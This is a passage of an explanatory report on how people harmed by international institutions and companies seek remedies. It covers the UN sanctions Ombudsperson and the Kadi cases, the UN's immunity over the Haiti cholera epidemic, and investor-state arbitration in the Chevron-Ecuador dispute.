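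There seems to be no publicly known NCP complaint against a company over the AI models it develops. NCPs received 13 complaints in 2025 about the information and communication sector, which includes AI and social media companies, so there may be such a complaint among them. Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures* records a complaint that went to the UN instead, over the company's alleged effects on the climate and human rights. The Special Procedures are independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. They can write to a company and publish its answer, but they do not offer mediation as an NCP would and, like NCPs, cannot order a remedy.

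## The UN sanctions Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson of the UN Security Council comes much closer to forcing a result than an OECD contact point, which cannot make a company do anything, even though the Council is more powerful than any company. People on the Council's Al-Qaida sanctions list can ask the Ombudsperson to review their case. If the Ombudsperson recommends taking a person off the list, the sanctions on that person end unless governments take an unusual step to keep them. The Council accepted this arrangement after European judges had begun striking down the sanctions in Europe.

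### What listing does to a person

The list dates from 1999, when the Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban. The Council later extended it to Al-Qaida and then to Islamic State. A committee of all 15 Council members decides whom to add. Listing brings an assets freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, as the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) sets out for a man listed that March.

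Every UN member state has to enforce these measures. Banks must block the person's accounts, nobody may pay them a wage or send them money, and other countries must turn them away at the border. The committee can make exceptions for food, rent, medicine or a lawyer. The measures have no end date. The freeze also affects relatives who depend on the person's income.

A person can be sanctioned without a conviction. A government proposes a name with a statement of reasons, and the committee adds it if no member objects. The Council regards the sanctions as preventive, and a person who got a hearing in advance could move their money before it was frozen. That is a good reason not to hold a hearing before the freeze, but it does not explain why there should be none afterwards.

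In the early years, only a government could ask the committee to delist someone, so a listed person depended on a government's willingness to act, like anyone who relies on diplomatic protection. All 15 members had to agree, so the government that had proposed the name could block the request if it sat on the Council. In December 2006 the Council opened a Focal Point for De-listing, an office that listed people could apply to directly, but it only passed their requests on to governments.

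### The Kadi cases

In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe. The United States suspected him of financing Al-Qaida through a charitable foundation, which he denied. Kadi could not sue the Security Council. But the European Union carries out UN sanctions through its own regulations, so he could go to the EU's courts to challenge the regulation that froze his assets.

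Kadi lost at first. In 2005 the lower EU court held that it could review the Security Council's decisions only against a few norms that no state may ever set aside. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It said that it was reviewing an EU regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, and that EU law must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN obligation. Nobody had shown Kadi the evidence against him, so he could not answer it and no judge could assess it. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons, invited his comments and kept him on the EU's list.

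The judgment was a serious problem for the Security Council, which relies on governments to freeze assets and stop travellers at borders. If European courts kept annulling the freezes, European governments would have to disobey either the Council or their own judges. In December 2009, fifteen months after the judgment, the Council created the office of the Ombudsperson.

At first the Ombudsperson could only analyse a case for the committee, which still had to agree unanimously before it delisted anyone. The EU's General Court pointed to this weakness in September 2010, when it annulled Kadi's listing a second time. In June 2011 the Security Council changed the rule so that the Ombudsperson's recommendation to delist takes effect unless governments stop it.

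The order of events suggests that the courts caused much of this reform, though a group of mostly European governments had also been pressing for fairer procedures. In January 2010, Britain's Supreme Court struck down some of the British rules that carried out the sanctions. The World Bank's Inspection Panel was created in a similar way, when the US Congress threatened to withhold money. In both cases, people with a grievance got a hearing because somebody else could impose consequences on the institution for refusing one.

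Kadi took his case to the new Ombudsperson, and the committee delisted him in October 2012, eleven years after listing him. The European Court of Justice still ruled on the EU's appeal in July 2013. It held that the authorities must have evidence for at least one of the reasons for a listing, and that they had produced none to counter Kadi's detailed denials. It also found that even the reformed UN procedure did not give listed people effective judicial protection.

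### How a petition proceeds

The petition of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman who fought in Bosnia in the 1990s and later went to prison in France for violent crimes, shows how long each stage takes. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who became the fourth Ombudsperson in 2022, gives the dates in his report to the Council, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025).

| Stage | Time limit | Dumont's petition |
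|---|---|---|
| Ombudsperson accepts the petition and sends it to the committee | – | December 28, 2023 |
| Gathering information from governments | 4 months, plus up to 2 | Finished June 28, 2024 |
| Talking to the petitioner and writing the report | 2 months, plus up to 2 | Report submitted October 28, 2024 |
| Committee reads the report and hears the Ombudsperson | At least 15 days' reading time after translation | Heard December 23, 2024 |
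| Committee can overrule a recommendation to delist | 60 days | Delisted February 21, 2025 |
| Petitioner gets formal notice and an edited copy of the report | – | March 19, 2025 |

Petitioners write to the Ombudsperson directly. They do not need a lawyer, though 64 of the first 112 had one. Someone who has been refused can try again, but only with relevant new information.

The Ombudsperson first asks governments for information, including the one that proposed the listing and those of the petitioner's nationality and residence, but they do not have to answer. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, writes that some governments reply thoroughly, while others do not reply or say only that they oppose delisting. In the one case completed in the preceding six months, five governments had not replied. He does not count their silence against the petitioner, and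 says it may mean that there is no evidence to justify the listing.

In the next stage, called dialogue, the Ombudsperson puts the information to the petitioner and, where possible, travels to interview them, because it is hard to judge from documents whether somebody has really broken with a group. According to a report by the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021), one government told the previous Ombudsperson that it would prevent him from meeting the petitioner, so the two spoke by video. In a more recent case, security risks ruled out direct contact, so Malanjum interviewed a relative and a lawyer instead.

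The Ombudsperson must then assess in the report whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. A petitioner can win by showing that the allegations were never true or that they no longer are. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, explains that even a conviction by a national court does not settle the matter, since the court may have considered a different question under a different standard. He also stresses that the Ombudsperson does not review the original decision to list. Dumont's delisting therefore does not mean that the committee was wrong to list him. The public cannot find out why he succeeded because the reports are confidential.

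### The decision rule

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, it stays there unless a committee member proposes delisting and all the others agree. Malanjum's reports of September 2024 and March 2025 give dates for three refusals, and in each case the committee decided on the day it heard him.

A recommendation to delist works the other way round. The sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless one of two things happens first:

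- All 15 members agree to keep the person on the list.
- The members disagree, and one of them asks for the question to go to the Security Council itself. The Council then has 60 days to decide, and the sanctions stay in force until it does.

Dumont came off the list exactly 60 days after the committee heard his case.

Under the old rule, a single government could keep someone on the list by objecting to their removal. Now an objection in the committee keeps the person listed only if every other member agrees. The second exception matters because the Council votes under its usual rules, which give Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States a veto. Any of the five could therefore probably keep a person listed by having the case referred to the Council and then blocking the removal. But that government would have to use its veto to defend a listing that an independent reviewer had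 studied for months and found unjustified.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson stated in 2024 that the sanctions committee had never overturned a recommendation, and no government is known to have sent a case to the Security Council. The UN mission in Kosovo, by contrast, followed none of its human rights panel's recommendations. Much of the difference lies in what happens if officials do nothing after a recommendation in the person's favor, since a sanctions petitioner comes off the list, whereas a complainant in Kosovo got nothing.

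The record may also be unbroken because an Ombudsperson who expects a powerful government to refer a case hesitates to recommend delisting, and nobody outside would know. Malanjum's account counts against this. In *Remarks of Ombudsperson, Mr. Richard Malanjum* (2023), he told the committee that no one had ever approached him, directly or indirectly, about how to decide a case. Less than a year later, however, he wrote that governments should not try to "influence or coax" the Ombudsperson.

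### What petitioners have obtained

By March 28, 2025, the office had accepted 112 petitions since it opened in 2010, up from 111 in September 2024. Of the 105 that had reached a decision, the committee had granted 72 and refused 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations had come off the list. The committee had also delisted four people before the Ombudsperson finished reviewing their cases. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) records another successful petition on June 9, 2025, which would bring the number granted to 73.

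More than two thirds of decided petitions have succeeded, and success brings more here than at most mechanisms. Successful petitioners regain the use of their money and the freedom to travel, although some banks may remain wary of them. A complainant who wins a finding at a development bank may still wait years for a house.

The overall figure hides a decline. Comparing the office's running totals at different dates gives the results for each period.

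| Period | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to early 2018 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| Early 2018 to late 2021 | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Late 2021 to March 2025 | 7 | 10 | 41% |

The most likely reason is that the easiest cases came first. After September 11 the committee added many names quickly, and some of those people had strong grounds for delisting by the time the office opened. Later petitions include more from people who had already failed once. Governments may also now supply better information, or later Ombudspersons may have been stricter. The recent numbers are small, and outsiders cannot test any of these explanations because the reports are secret.

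The five most recent decisions in Malanjum's reports each took 12 to 14 months from the day the committee received the petition. In all five, gathering information took the full six months that the extended deadline allows. The Ombudsperson can shorten that stage if the government that proposed the listing does not oppose the petition, but in recent cases at least one such government did.

Few listed people apply. Malanjum thinks many do not know the office exists, especially in Southeast Asia, so he gave talks there and recruited lawyers willing to work for free. He also proposed sending every new listing to the Ombudsperson automatically after a set period. That would have helped people too frightened, poor or isolated to apply, but the Council still leaves it to listed people to apply themselves.

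### Secret evidence and no compensation

Many listings rest on intelligence that governments will not show to the person concerned. The office has agreements or arrangements with 22 partners for access to classified information, plus one made for a single case. These let the Ombudsperson consider material that the petitioner may never see. The same difficulty arises at the US Data Protection Review Court, which rules on complaints about American surveillance.

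Malanjum believes petitioners should know the core of the case against them and be able to respond to it. In 2021 the office and the committee began giving petitioners an edited copy of the full report instead of a summary, and the Council wrote this practice into its rules in June 2024. But petitioners receive the copy after the decision, so they can use it only to prepare another petition.

One government has suggested publishing the reports on people who have been delisted. Malanjum sees a benefit in letting the public follow the reasoning, but warns that governments might share less information if they expected it to be published.

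The Ombudsperson cannot award compensation. A man who spent ten years on the list by mistake gets his frozen money back but nothing for the business he lost. He also gets no official statement that the listing was a mistake, because the review considers only whether it is justified now.

### A consultant in charge of the review

The UN employs the Ombudsperson as a consultant, although the Council calls the Ombudsperson independent. Malanjum told the committee in 2023 that he worked on a series of contracts of varying length, with no guarantee of the next one. The UN department that serves the committee also supplied his two staff, approved his travel and evaluated his performance under its guidelines for consultants. As a consultant he could not carry the UN travel document, which mattered because he visited suspected terrorists in countries that may not otherwise recognise his immunity.

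The Ombudsperson thanked UN officials for making informal arrangements to protect the office's independence, but objected that their successors could undo those arrangements. He asked for a different employment status, which he said would cost very little. When he reported in March 2025, he was still a consultant.

The UN's cash shortage made the work harder. In one case Malanjum had to cancel his interviews with the petitioner and a character witness because there was no money for the trip. The committee allowed two more months, and he went once the money arrived. Slower translation also delayed the committee's decisions, because members wait for the report in all six official languages.

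Malanjum resigned in March 2025, with effect from October 1. The UN Secretary-General had reappointed him until February 2027 (*Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, 2024), so he left more than 16 months early. In his March report, he does not explain why he resigned, but says he gave long notice so that the UN could avoid a vacancy.

He had reason to be concerned, because the Ombudsperson has no deputy. Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-CJ Richard Malanjum now UN Security Council’s Ombudsperson* (2022) shows that the second Ombudsperson, Catherine Marchi-Uhel, left in 2017 and her successor started only in 2018. In between, she had to return to New York to present two reports she had already submitted. While the post is empty, nobody can make a recommendation, and the sanctions on people with pending petitions continue.

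Disputes among Council members also left the committee without a permanent chair until late May 2025, and again in 2026. Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) describes how the Council's monthly presidents stood in and did only urgent work, which included requests to list new people. Dumont's case shows that a delisting can go through without a permanent chair, but a committee doing only urgent work is unlikely to hurry one.

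### How close it comes to a court

People who see the Ombudsperson as nearly a court can point out that an independent person hears the petitioner, tests the information against a fixed standard and writes a reasoned report, and that the losing side has so far always complied. Malanjum, a former judge, calls the role "quasi-judicial" and cites a 2016 judgment by the EU's General Court as recognising that delisting requests belong with the Ombudsperson and not with national or regional courts.

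The opposing argument is that the Ombudsperson lacks the guarantees a judge normally has. The Ombudsperson has no secure post, cannot order a party to produce evidence, cannot rule that the original decision was unlawful and does not publish the reasons. The Council can override a recommendation, and it can end the arrangement by not renewing the office's mandate, which expires on June 17, 2027.

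The Council can also delist people for reasons unrelated to any review. In November 2025 it passed a resolution removing Syria's transitional president and interior minister from the list, according to *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. Delegates welcomed the decision as a way to help Syria's economy recover. It may well have been sensible, but it was a diplomatic decision, and an ordinary petitioner has nothing comparable to offer.

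As long as governments keep accepting the Ombudsperson's recommendations, a successful petition is much like winning in court. The European judges were right in 2013 to ask for more, because their power to annul an asset freeze was part of what made governments accept those recommendations. Without that power, a permanent member would have less to lose by referring a case to the Security Council and vetoing the petitioner's removal from the list.

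### People on the Council's other lists

The Ombudsperson reviews only the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list. People the Council sanctions over conflicts in Libya, Yemen, South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and elsewhere have to use the Focal Point, as do people listed for links to the Taliban. People on the Taliban list could originally go to the Ombudsperson, but in June 2011 the Council moved them to a separate list and ended their access to the Ombudsperson. On the same day, it strengthened the Ombudsperson's recommendations for those still covered.

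For most of its history, the Focal Point mainly forwarded requests to the government that had proposed the listing and to the governments of the person's countries of nationality and residence. If no government took up a request, it lapsed without any independent review of the evidence.

In July 2024 the Council expanded the Focal Point's role through resolution 2744, allowing it to deal directly with petitioners, collect information from governments and pass it to the committee concerned. This gives petitioners a better chance of having the committee hear their side. But the Council did not extend the 2011 rule to these lists, so a single committee member can still keep a person on them by objecting.

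## Cholera in Haiti and the immunity of the United Nations

European courts helped people on the UN's sanctions list get an independent review, but Haitians who caught cholera after UN peacekeepers brought it to their country found no court willing to help them. The UN eventually apologised but never heard their claims.

### How cholera reached Haiti

Haiti had no recorded history of cholera before October 2010. The UN's peacekeeping mission there, MINUSTAH, had a camp at Meille, a village on a stream that feeds the Artibonite, the country's longest river. In the second week of October, new troops from Nepal began arriving at the camp. They had trained in Kathmandu, where cholera had broken out in September.

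Villagers in Meille fell ill within days. Piarroux, Barrais and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the Cholera Epidemic, Haiti*, traced the first hospital patients to a family there. Haitian investigators had seen a pipe carrying sewage from the camp into the stream, which villagers used for drinking and cooking. Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, writes in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2016) that on October 16 or 17 a contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks, found the disposal pit full, and dumped the waste where it also ran into the stream.

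On October 19 the disease appeared almost simultaneously in seven districts along the lower Artibonite. Less than 48 hours after the first alert, health workers there had counted 3,020 cases and 129 deaths. Piarroux and colleagues found that the disease had spread along the river. Districts downstream of Meille had more than four times as many cases as others, after adjusting for population and location, while distance from the nearest town made no significant difference. Camps for survivors of that January's earthquake had few cases in the first six weeks, which counts against the earthquake as the cause of the outbreak.

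Some scientists instead thought that harmless bacteria already living in Haiti's coastal waters had turned dangerous when conditions changed. *The 2010 Cholera Outbreak in Haiti* (Orata, Keim and Boucher, 2014) reviews the genetic studies that led most researchers to reject this theory. In one study, three samples from Haiti differed from three Nepalese samples by only one or two letters of their core genetic code. Another dated the bacteria's most recent common ancestor to between July 23 and October 17, 2010, which fits the soldiers' movements.

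The evidence that the camp was the source is circumstantial, because no independent party tested the soldiers. But it is very strong, because the map of cases and the genetic evidence both point to the camp.

The UN's own panel of experts reported in 2011 that the source was contamination of the stream "as a result of human activity". The panel also blamed a "confluence of circumstances", including Haiti's poor sanitation and health care, and said the outbreak was nobody's fault. Poor sanitation helps explain why so many people fell ill, but not how the bacteria got to Haiti. In 2013 the panel's members named people at the camp as the most likely source. They explained that they had meant that nobody introduced cholera deliberately, but a claim of negligence does not require intent.

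By late May 2016 the UN had recorded 779,212 infections and 9,145 deaths. The true number of deaths is probably higher, because many people died without reaching a clinic.

### Immunity and the duty to settle

The UN's immunity from lawsuits comes from a treaty, the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Under Section 2, the UN has immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives it in a particular case. Section 29 requires the UN to "make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of contract disputes and other disputes "of a private law character". Private law disputes are those that could arise between two private parties, for example over an unpaid bill or a road accident.

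For peacekeeping missions, the UN also signs an agreement with the host government. Its agreement with Haiti covered claims for injury, illness or death "arising from or directly attributed to MINUSTAH" and provided for a standing claims commission, the joint tribunal in the UN's model agreement. The UN and Haiti never set up the commission, so Haitians had to take their claims to UN officials.

UN officials do pay claims, but in 1998 the General Assembly limited what they can offer people harmed by peacekeeping. Compensation for injury, illness or death follows local standards, cannot exceed US$50,000, and covers only economic loss.

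### The claims, from 2011 to 2016

On November 3, 2011, lawyers filed a petition with the mission on behalf of about 5,000 cholera victims. They asked for a fair hearing, compensation, action to prevent further infections, and a public apology that acknowledged the UN's responsibility.

The UN took 16 months to reply. In February 2013 its chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, expressed sympathy but wrote that the claims were "not receivable" under Section 29, because considering them would involve "a review of political and policy matters". The victims' lawyers asked for a mediator, or at least a meeting. O'Brien refused both in July because she considered the claims not receivable.

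The word "receivable" mattered because the UN has to offer a procedure only for private law disputes. UN officials classified the claims as something else, so the UN did not have to let anyone independent hear them. No outside body could review that classification. The IFC's board had similar control over the Cambodian borrowers' case.

In October 2013 a group of victims sued the UN in a federal court in New York. The UN did not appear, but the US government asked the judge to dismiss the case, and he did so in January 2015. The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Georges v. United Nations* on August 18, 2016.

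The victims mainly argued that the UN is immune only if it offers another way to settle claims. They read the two sections of the Convention as a bargain in which states closed their courts to claims against the UN and the UN agreed to provide an alternative in return. The UN had encouraged this reading in 1998, when its lawyers told the International Court of Justice that immunity "does not leave a plaintiff without remedy", because a claimant would have another means of settlement. The victims also cited European rulings that tied an organisation's immunity to the existence of an alternative, including a 1998 Paris judgment about UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency.

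The Second Circuit rejected the argument because of the treaty's wording. Section 2 has one exception, for an express waiver, and the judges inferred that the drafters had intended no others. They also found no words such as "if" or "provided that" making immunity conditional on Section 29. They gave great weight to the US government's reading of the treaty, which matched their own. They found that the Paris judgment did not apply because it concerned a separate agreement between France and UNESCO.

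The victims next argued that the UN had broken the Convention and so lost its benefits. The court did not decide whether the UN had broken it. It held that under American law, individuals normally cannot rely on a breach of a treaty unless a government objects, and no government had objected.

This left the victims dependent on Haiti's government. The Convention's procedure for disputes between the UN and a member state ends in an opinion from the International Court of Justice that both sides must accept, but Haiti has not used the procedure.

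The ruling is hard to fault as a reading of the text. There is also a practical case for it, since otherwise judges in any country could lift the UN's immunity by finding its complaint procedures inadequate. But it leaves people harmed by the UN with no way to enforce the duty the UN owes them. Section 29 is worded more firmly than the International Law Commission's new draft guidelines on settling such disputes, which suggests that better guidelines alone would not have helped the Haitians.

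In *LaVenture et al v. United Nations*, other victims argued instead that the UN had waived its immunity by repeatedly accepting liability for damage caused by peacekeepers. That suit failed too. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision against the IFC did not help them, because it interpreted an American statute, whereas the UN's immunity rests on the Convention.

### The UN's best defence

The UN has never published the legal opinion behind its refusal, and its reasons are known mainly from a few letters and from Alston. He called the refusal "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating", but the UN's reasons still deserve a fair assessment.

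One reason is that the claims were about public policy. The UN has rejected claims over its peacekeepers' failure to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994 and the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995. To decide those claims, a tribunal would have had to judge how commanders should have used their troops under a Security Council mandate. Part of the Haitian case was somewhat similar, because whether to test soldiers for cholera before sending them abroad is a question about how the UN runs missions everywhere, and the answer affects how fast it can respond to a crisis.

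The claims about sewage differ from those about testing because hotel and factory operators also have to keep waste out of their neighbours' drinking water, and the neighbours can sue those who don't. Alston points out that almost any claim against the UN involves examining some internal policy, so if that were enough to block a claim, nobody could ever recover damages. The UN regularly deals with negligence claims over traffic accidents, which can raise questions about how it trains drivers and maintains vehicles. It could have heard the sewage claims even if it refused the ones about testing.

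The refusal also looks unusual given the UN's record. A former official who handled such claims for ten years could identify only one other case that the UN had refused on this ground. That case concerned lead poisoning in camps the UN mission in Kosovo had set up for displaced people. But the UN keeps its settlements confidential, so outsiders cannot check how consistent it has been.

The other reason is money. The victims who sued in New York asked for US$100,000 for each death and US$50,000 for each illness. For everyone in the official count, that would come to almost US$40 billion, nearly five times what the UN then spent on peacekeeping in a year. A bill of that size could have ended missions that protect people in other countries. Governments might also have become reluctant to send troops, though under its own rules the UN would bear most of the cost.

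Under its own limits, the UN would have owed much less. At the maximum of US$50,000 each, the 9,145 recorded deaths would have cost about US$457 million. Compensation for people who fell ill and recovered would have depended on what they lost. A person who earned US$2.42 a day, Haiti's poverty line, and missed two weeks of work lost about US$34. Paying that amount for all 779,212 recorded infections would have cost roughly US$26 million, before medical costs.

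These figures are rough, and the bill could have been higher. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, which the victims' lawyers would surely have alleged, and processing hundreds of thousands of claims would have been expensive. Still, the figures suggest a bill in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The UN could also have negotiated a lump sum, as it did in the 1960s for Europeans harmed by its operation in the Congo.

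The Congo settlements also show that the UN can pay compensation without weakening its immunity. In its 1965 agreement with Belgium, the UN accepted financial liability for unlawful acts by its agents and stated that this was "without prejudice" to its immunity. The UN could have done the same in Haiti.

### An apology and a trust fund

The UN changed its position under public pressure. In August 2016 a draft of Alston's report leaked to the *New York Times*. The UN then acknowledged that it had played a part in the outbreak and promised a new approach, the same week it won the appeal in New York.

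On December 1 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised to the Haitian people before the General Assembly. He said in *Secretary-General Apologizes for United Nations Role in Haiti Cholera Epidemic* that the UN "simply did not do enough" about the outbreak and its spread, and he accepted a "moral responsibility" to act, but not legal responsibility. CGLJ's *UN Pledges Assistance to Haiti Cholera Victims, Avoids Legal Responsibility* (2016) reports that his deputy had already defended this approach, saying that the UN could combine "a firm legal position with compassion".

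The apology had value because the victims had asked for one five years earlier and the UN had spent much of that time disputing the source of the disease. Ban also asked governments for about US$400 million over two years, partly to treat and prevent cholera and partly to provide "material assistance and support" to the people most severely affected. He left open whether bereaved families would receive cash, noting that the UN would have to identify the dead and be sure it had enough money.

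The UN did not raise enough money for the plan. The General Assembly could have charged member states, as it does for peacekeeping, but Ban asked for donations instead. UN diplomats told The Lancet (2017) that pressure from powerful states, including the United States, had ruled out a compulsory charge, and that this let governments "off the hook".

| UN cholera fund for Haiti | US$ |
|---|---|
| Requested in 2016, for two years | About 400 million |
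| Donated by April 2018 | 8.7 million |
| Donated by the end of 2025 | 21.9 million |
| Spent by the end of 2024 | 17.8 million |

The donations amount to 5.5% of the request, or about US$28 for each person infected by May 2016. The donor list in the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that almost half came from the American aid agency USAID, although the United States had opposed a compulsory charge. France and Britain gave a little over US$600,000 each. Belize, Grenada and Palau gave US$79 each, probably because the UN had invited governments to donate their share of the mission's unspent budget. The World Bank and others paid separately for water and sanitation in Haiti, but the fund was the UN's main way of raising money for the victims themselves.

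There is no public record that the UN has compensated any victim individually. The fund has paid only UN agencies, and the two that run its projects for cholera victims, UNDP and UNOPS, received US$12.3 million. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UN Haiti Cholera Response MPTF 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes projects in 43 communities, including water points, latrines, a restored youth centre and a solar-powered mill. A family that lost its main earner gets the same from these projects as a neighbour who lost nobody, though in a poor village a water point may prevent more suffering than a small cash payment.

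Independent human rights experts appointed by the UN criticised this approach. HaitiLibre's *The UN inaction deprives Haitian victims of cholera of justice* reports their view that some victims preferred money and that the UN had apparently ruled it out without consulting them or studying in detail whether it could be done. A study by INURED, a Haitian research institute, concluded that a mix of individual payments and community projects was possible. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic Complaint Prompts UN Experts to Urge Justice for Haiti Cholera Epidemic* reports that the experts traced many of the shortcomings to the UN's refusal to accept legal responsibility. Governments can refuse to contribute much more easily when payment is voluntary than when it is legally owed.

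Cholera returned to Haiti in October 2022, after more than three years without a confirmed case. By the end of 2024, there had been 88,456 suspected cases and 1,351 deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti Cholera Resurgence Threatens Vulnerable Communities* (2025) reports another 2,852 suspected cases and 48 deaths in the first ten months of 2025. The UN's cholera fund received no donations in 2025. It sent its last US$1.36 million to UN agencies and had 56 cents left at the end of the year.

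## Investor-state arbitration and the Chevron–Ecuador dispute

Haiti's cholera victims could not enforce the UN's duty to give them a way to settle their claims. A foreign company in dispute with a government is often much better placed. Under an investment treaty, it can take the government before arbitrators whose decision is legally binding, then ask courts around the world to enforce that decision. This process, called investor-state arbitration, can end in an order to pay hundreds of millions of dollars, unlike a complaint to an OECD contact point.

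### How an investor sues a state

Suppose a Dutch company owns a mine in a country whose government cancels the mine's licence. The two governments have a treaty in which each promised to treat the other's investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. Each also agreed in advance to arbitrate with any of those investors who accuse it of breaking these promises. The treaty is in effect a standing offer to arbitrate, which the company accepts by filing a claim. The company does not need the Dutch government's permission, as it would under diplomatic protection, and many treaties let it skip the local courts.

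The company and the government usually appoint one arbitrator each. The two sides or their appointees choose a third, who presides. If they cannot agree, an outside official chooses the third arbitrator. Arbitrators usually award money, which can include profits the investor expected to make. They seldom order a government to restore a licence or repeal a law.

Two conventions make arbitration awards enforceable abroad. The 1965 convention of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, requires member states to treat the financial part of an ICSID award like a final judgment of their own courts. Only an ICSID committee can annul the award, on narrow grounds. The 1958 New York Convention covers most other awards and lets national courts refuse enforcement for a few reasons, such as a conflict with public policy. Investors cannot seize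 embassies or military property under either convention, so they look for commercial assets.

Investors use these powers regularly. In September 2026 a federal judge in Washington ordered Georgia to pay nearly US$350 million to a company whose hydroelectric project it had halted, according to Law360's *Georgia Ordered To Pay Enka $350 Million Plus Interest*. But governments often resist for years. The Global Legal Post's *Investors using media to pressurise states into paying $83bn* reports a consultancy's estimate that states owe more than US$83 billion in unpaid awards.

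### Cases, outcomes and sums

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, keeps the standard count of investor-state cases brought under treaties. Its *World Investment Report 2026* lists 1,463 known cases by the end of 2025, including 56 filed that year. The true number is higher because some cases are confidential. About 80% of the 2025 cases were against developing countries, and investors from developed countries brought about 70% of them.

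| Outcome of concluded cases, 1987–2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| State won | 38% |
| Investor won damages | 29% |
| Settled | 17% |
| Discontinued | 13% |
| State broke the treaty but owed no damages | 3% |

States win more often than investors, but investors may obtain something in nearly half of all cases if settlements, most of which are confidential, are counted. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) reports that between 2015 and 2024 investors claimed an average of US$982 million, and that arbitrators awarded an average of US$234 million in the cases where they awarded money. A few huge cases inflate both averages. The median award was US$40 million, which is still more than the UN's cholera fund for Haiti has raised.

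### The villagers' lawsuit

The American oil company Texaco began operating in Ecuador's northern Amazon in 1964 and left in 1992. Its subsidiary TexPet released contaminated water into rivers and stored waste in open pits. Entrepueblos' *UDAPT contra Chevron-Texaco* (2026), a dossier by a Spanish group that campaigns with the affected communities, puts the totals at more than 60 billion litres of toxic water and more than 900 pits. Chevron, which merged with Texaco in 2001, has never denied the pollution, according to Inside Climate News' *Latest Twist in Chevron’s Amazon Pollution Saga*. Chevron argues that Texaco cleaned up its share and that Ecuador's state oil company, which took over the fields, is responsible for the rest.

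In November 1993 residents sued Texaco in New York. While that case was pending, Texaco agreed to clean up some of the sites, and in return Ecuador's government released it from further environmental claims. The residents were not party to the deal. Texaco also argued that the lawsuit belonged in Ecuador, and in 2002 an American appeals court agreed.

So 48 residents sued Chevron in May 2003 in Lago Agrio, an oil town in the region. On February 14, 2011, Judge Nicolás Zambrano ordered Chevron to pay US$18.2 billion. Nearly half was a punitive sum that Chevron could avoid by apologising. Ecuador's National Court of Justice struck out that part in 2013, leaving about US$9.5 billion, and the Constitutional Court upheld the judgment in 2018.

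By then an American court had found that the villagers' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud. Chevron had sued Steven Donziger, the American lawyer who led their team, under a law against racketeering. In March 2014 Judge Lewis Kaplan found that Donziger's team had written much of the judgment and promised Zambrano US$500,000 from the proceeds. Kaplan barred Donziger and two of the villagers from enforcing the judgment in the United States or profiting from it. He did not decide who was responsible for the pollution. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 2016.

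Donziger denies bribing anyone, and Chevron's main witness to the bribe, former Ecuadorian judge Alberto Guerra, was a poor one. Chevron had paid him and moved him to the United States, and he later admitted lying about some details. But parts of the judgment matched internal documents that the villagers' lawyers had never filed in court. This evidence does not depend on Guerra's word, and it is very hard to explain innocently.

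Chevron had almost nothing left in Ecuador to seize, so the villagers tried to collect in Argentina, Brazil and Canada. Courts in all three countries rejected their claims. A central obstacle was that Chevron's local subsidiaries are separate companies that do not owe the parent's debts.

No court has ever decided, in a trial free of fraud, whether Chevron owes the villagers anything. When a party corrupts a trial, the natural remedy is a new trial, but the American courts had already sent the case to Ecuador, and Ecuador's courts considered it finished.

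### Chevron's claim against Ecuador

Chevron started its arbitration in 2009, before it lost in Lago Agrio, under an investment treaty that the United States and Ecuador signed in August 1993. Texaco had stopped operating in Ecuador before the treaty was signed, but the arbitrators accepted the case in 2012, treating the clean-up agreement as a continuation of Texaco's original investment. They also ordered Ecuador to prevent enforcement of the judgment while they considered the claim, and in 2013 they found that Ecuador had disobeyed.

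The main ruling is the *Second Partial Award on Track II* (2018), issued in a case administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. All three arbitrators, including the one Ecuador had appointed, found that Zambrano had let the villagers' lawyers ghostwrite at least material parts of the judgment in return for a promised bribe. Oil & Gas 360's *Ecuador Found Liable for Violating International Law* quotes them calling this "grossly improper by any moral, professional and legal standards". Because a state is responsible for its courts under international law, they found that Ecuador had denied Chevron justice. They ordered Ecuador to make the judgment unenforceable and to compensate Chevron.

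Ecuador's attorney general objected that an arbitration against the country should not have interfered in a dispute between Chevron and the villagers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tribunal condemns Ecuador's $9.5 billion ruling against Chevron*. The arbitrators noted that they could not stop individual villagers from pursuing their claims. IISD, a research institute that wants to reform the arbitration system, similarly criticizes the arbitrators in *Chevron to collect over USD 200 million in decade-old arbitration* for repeatedly interfering with a judgment that belonged to people outside the case.

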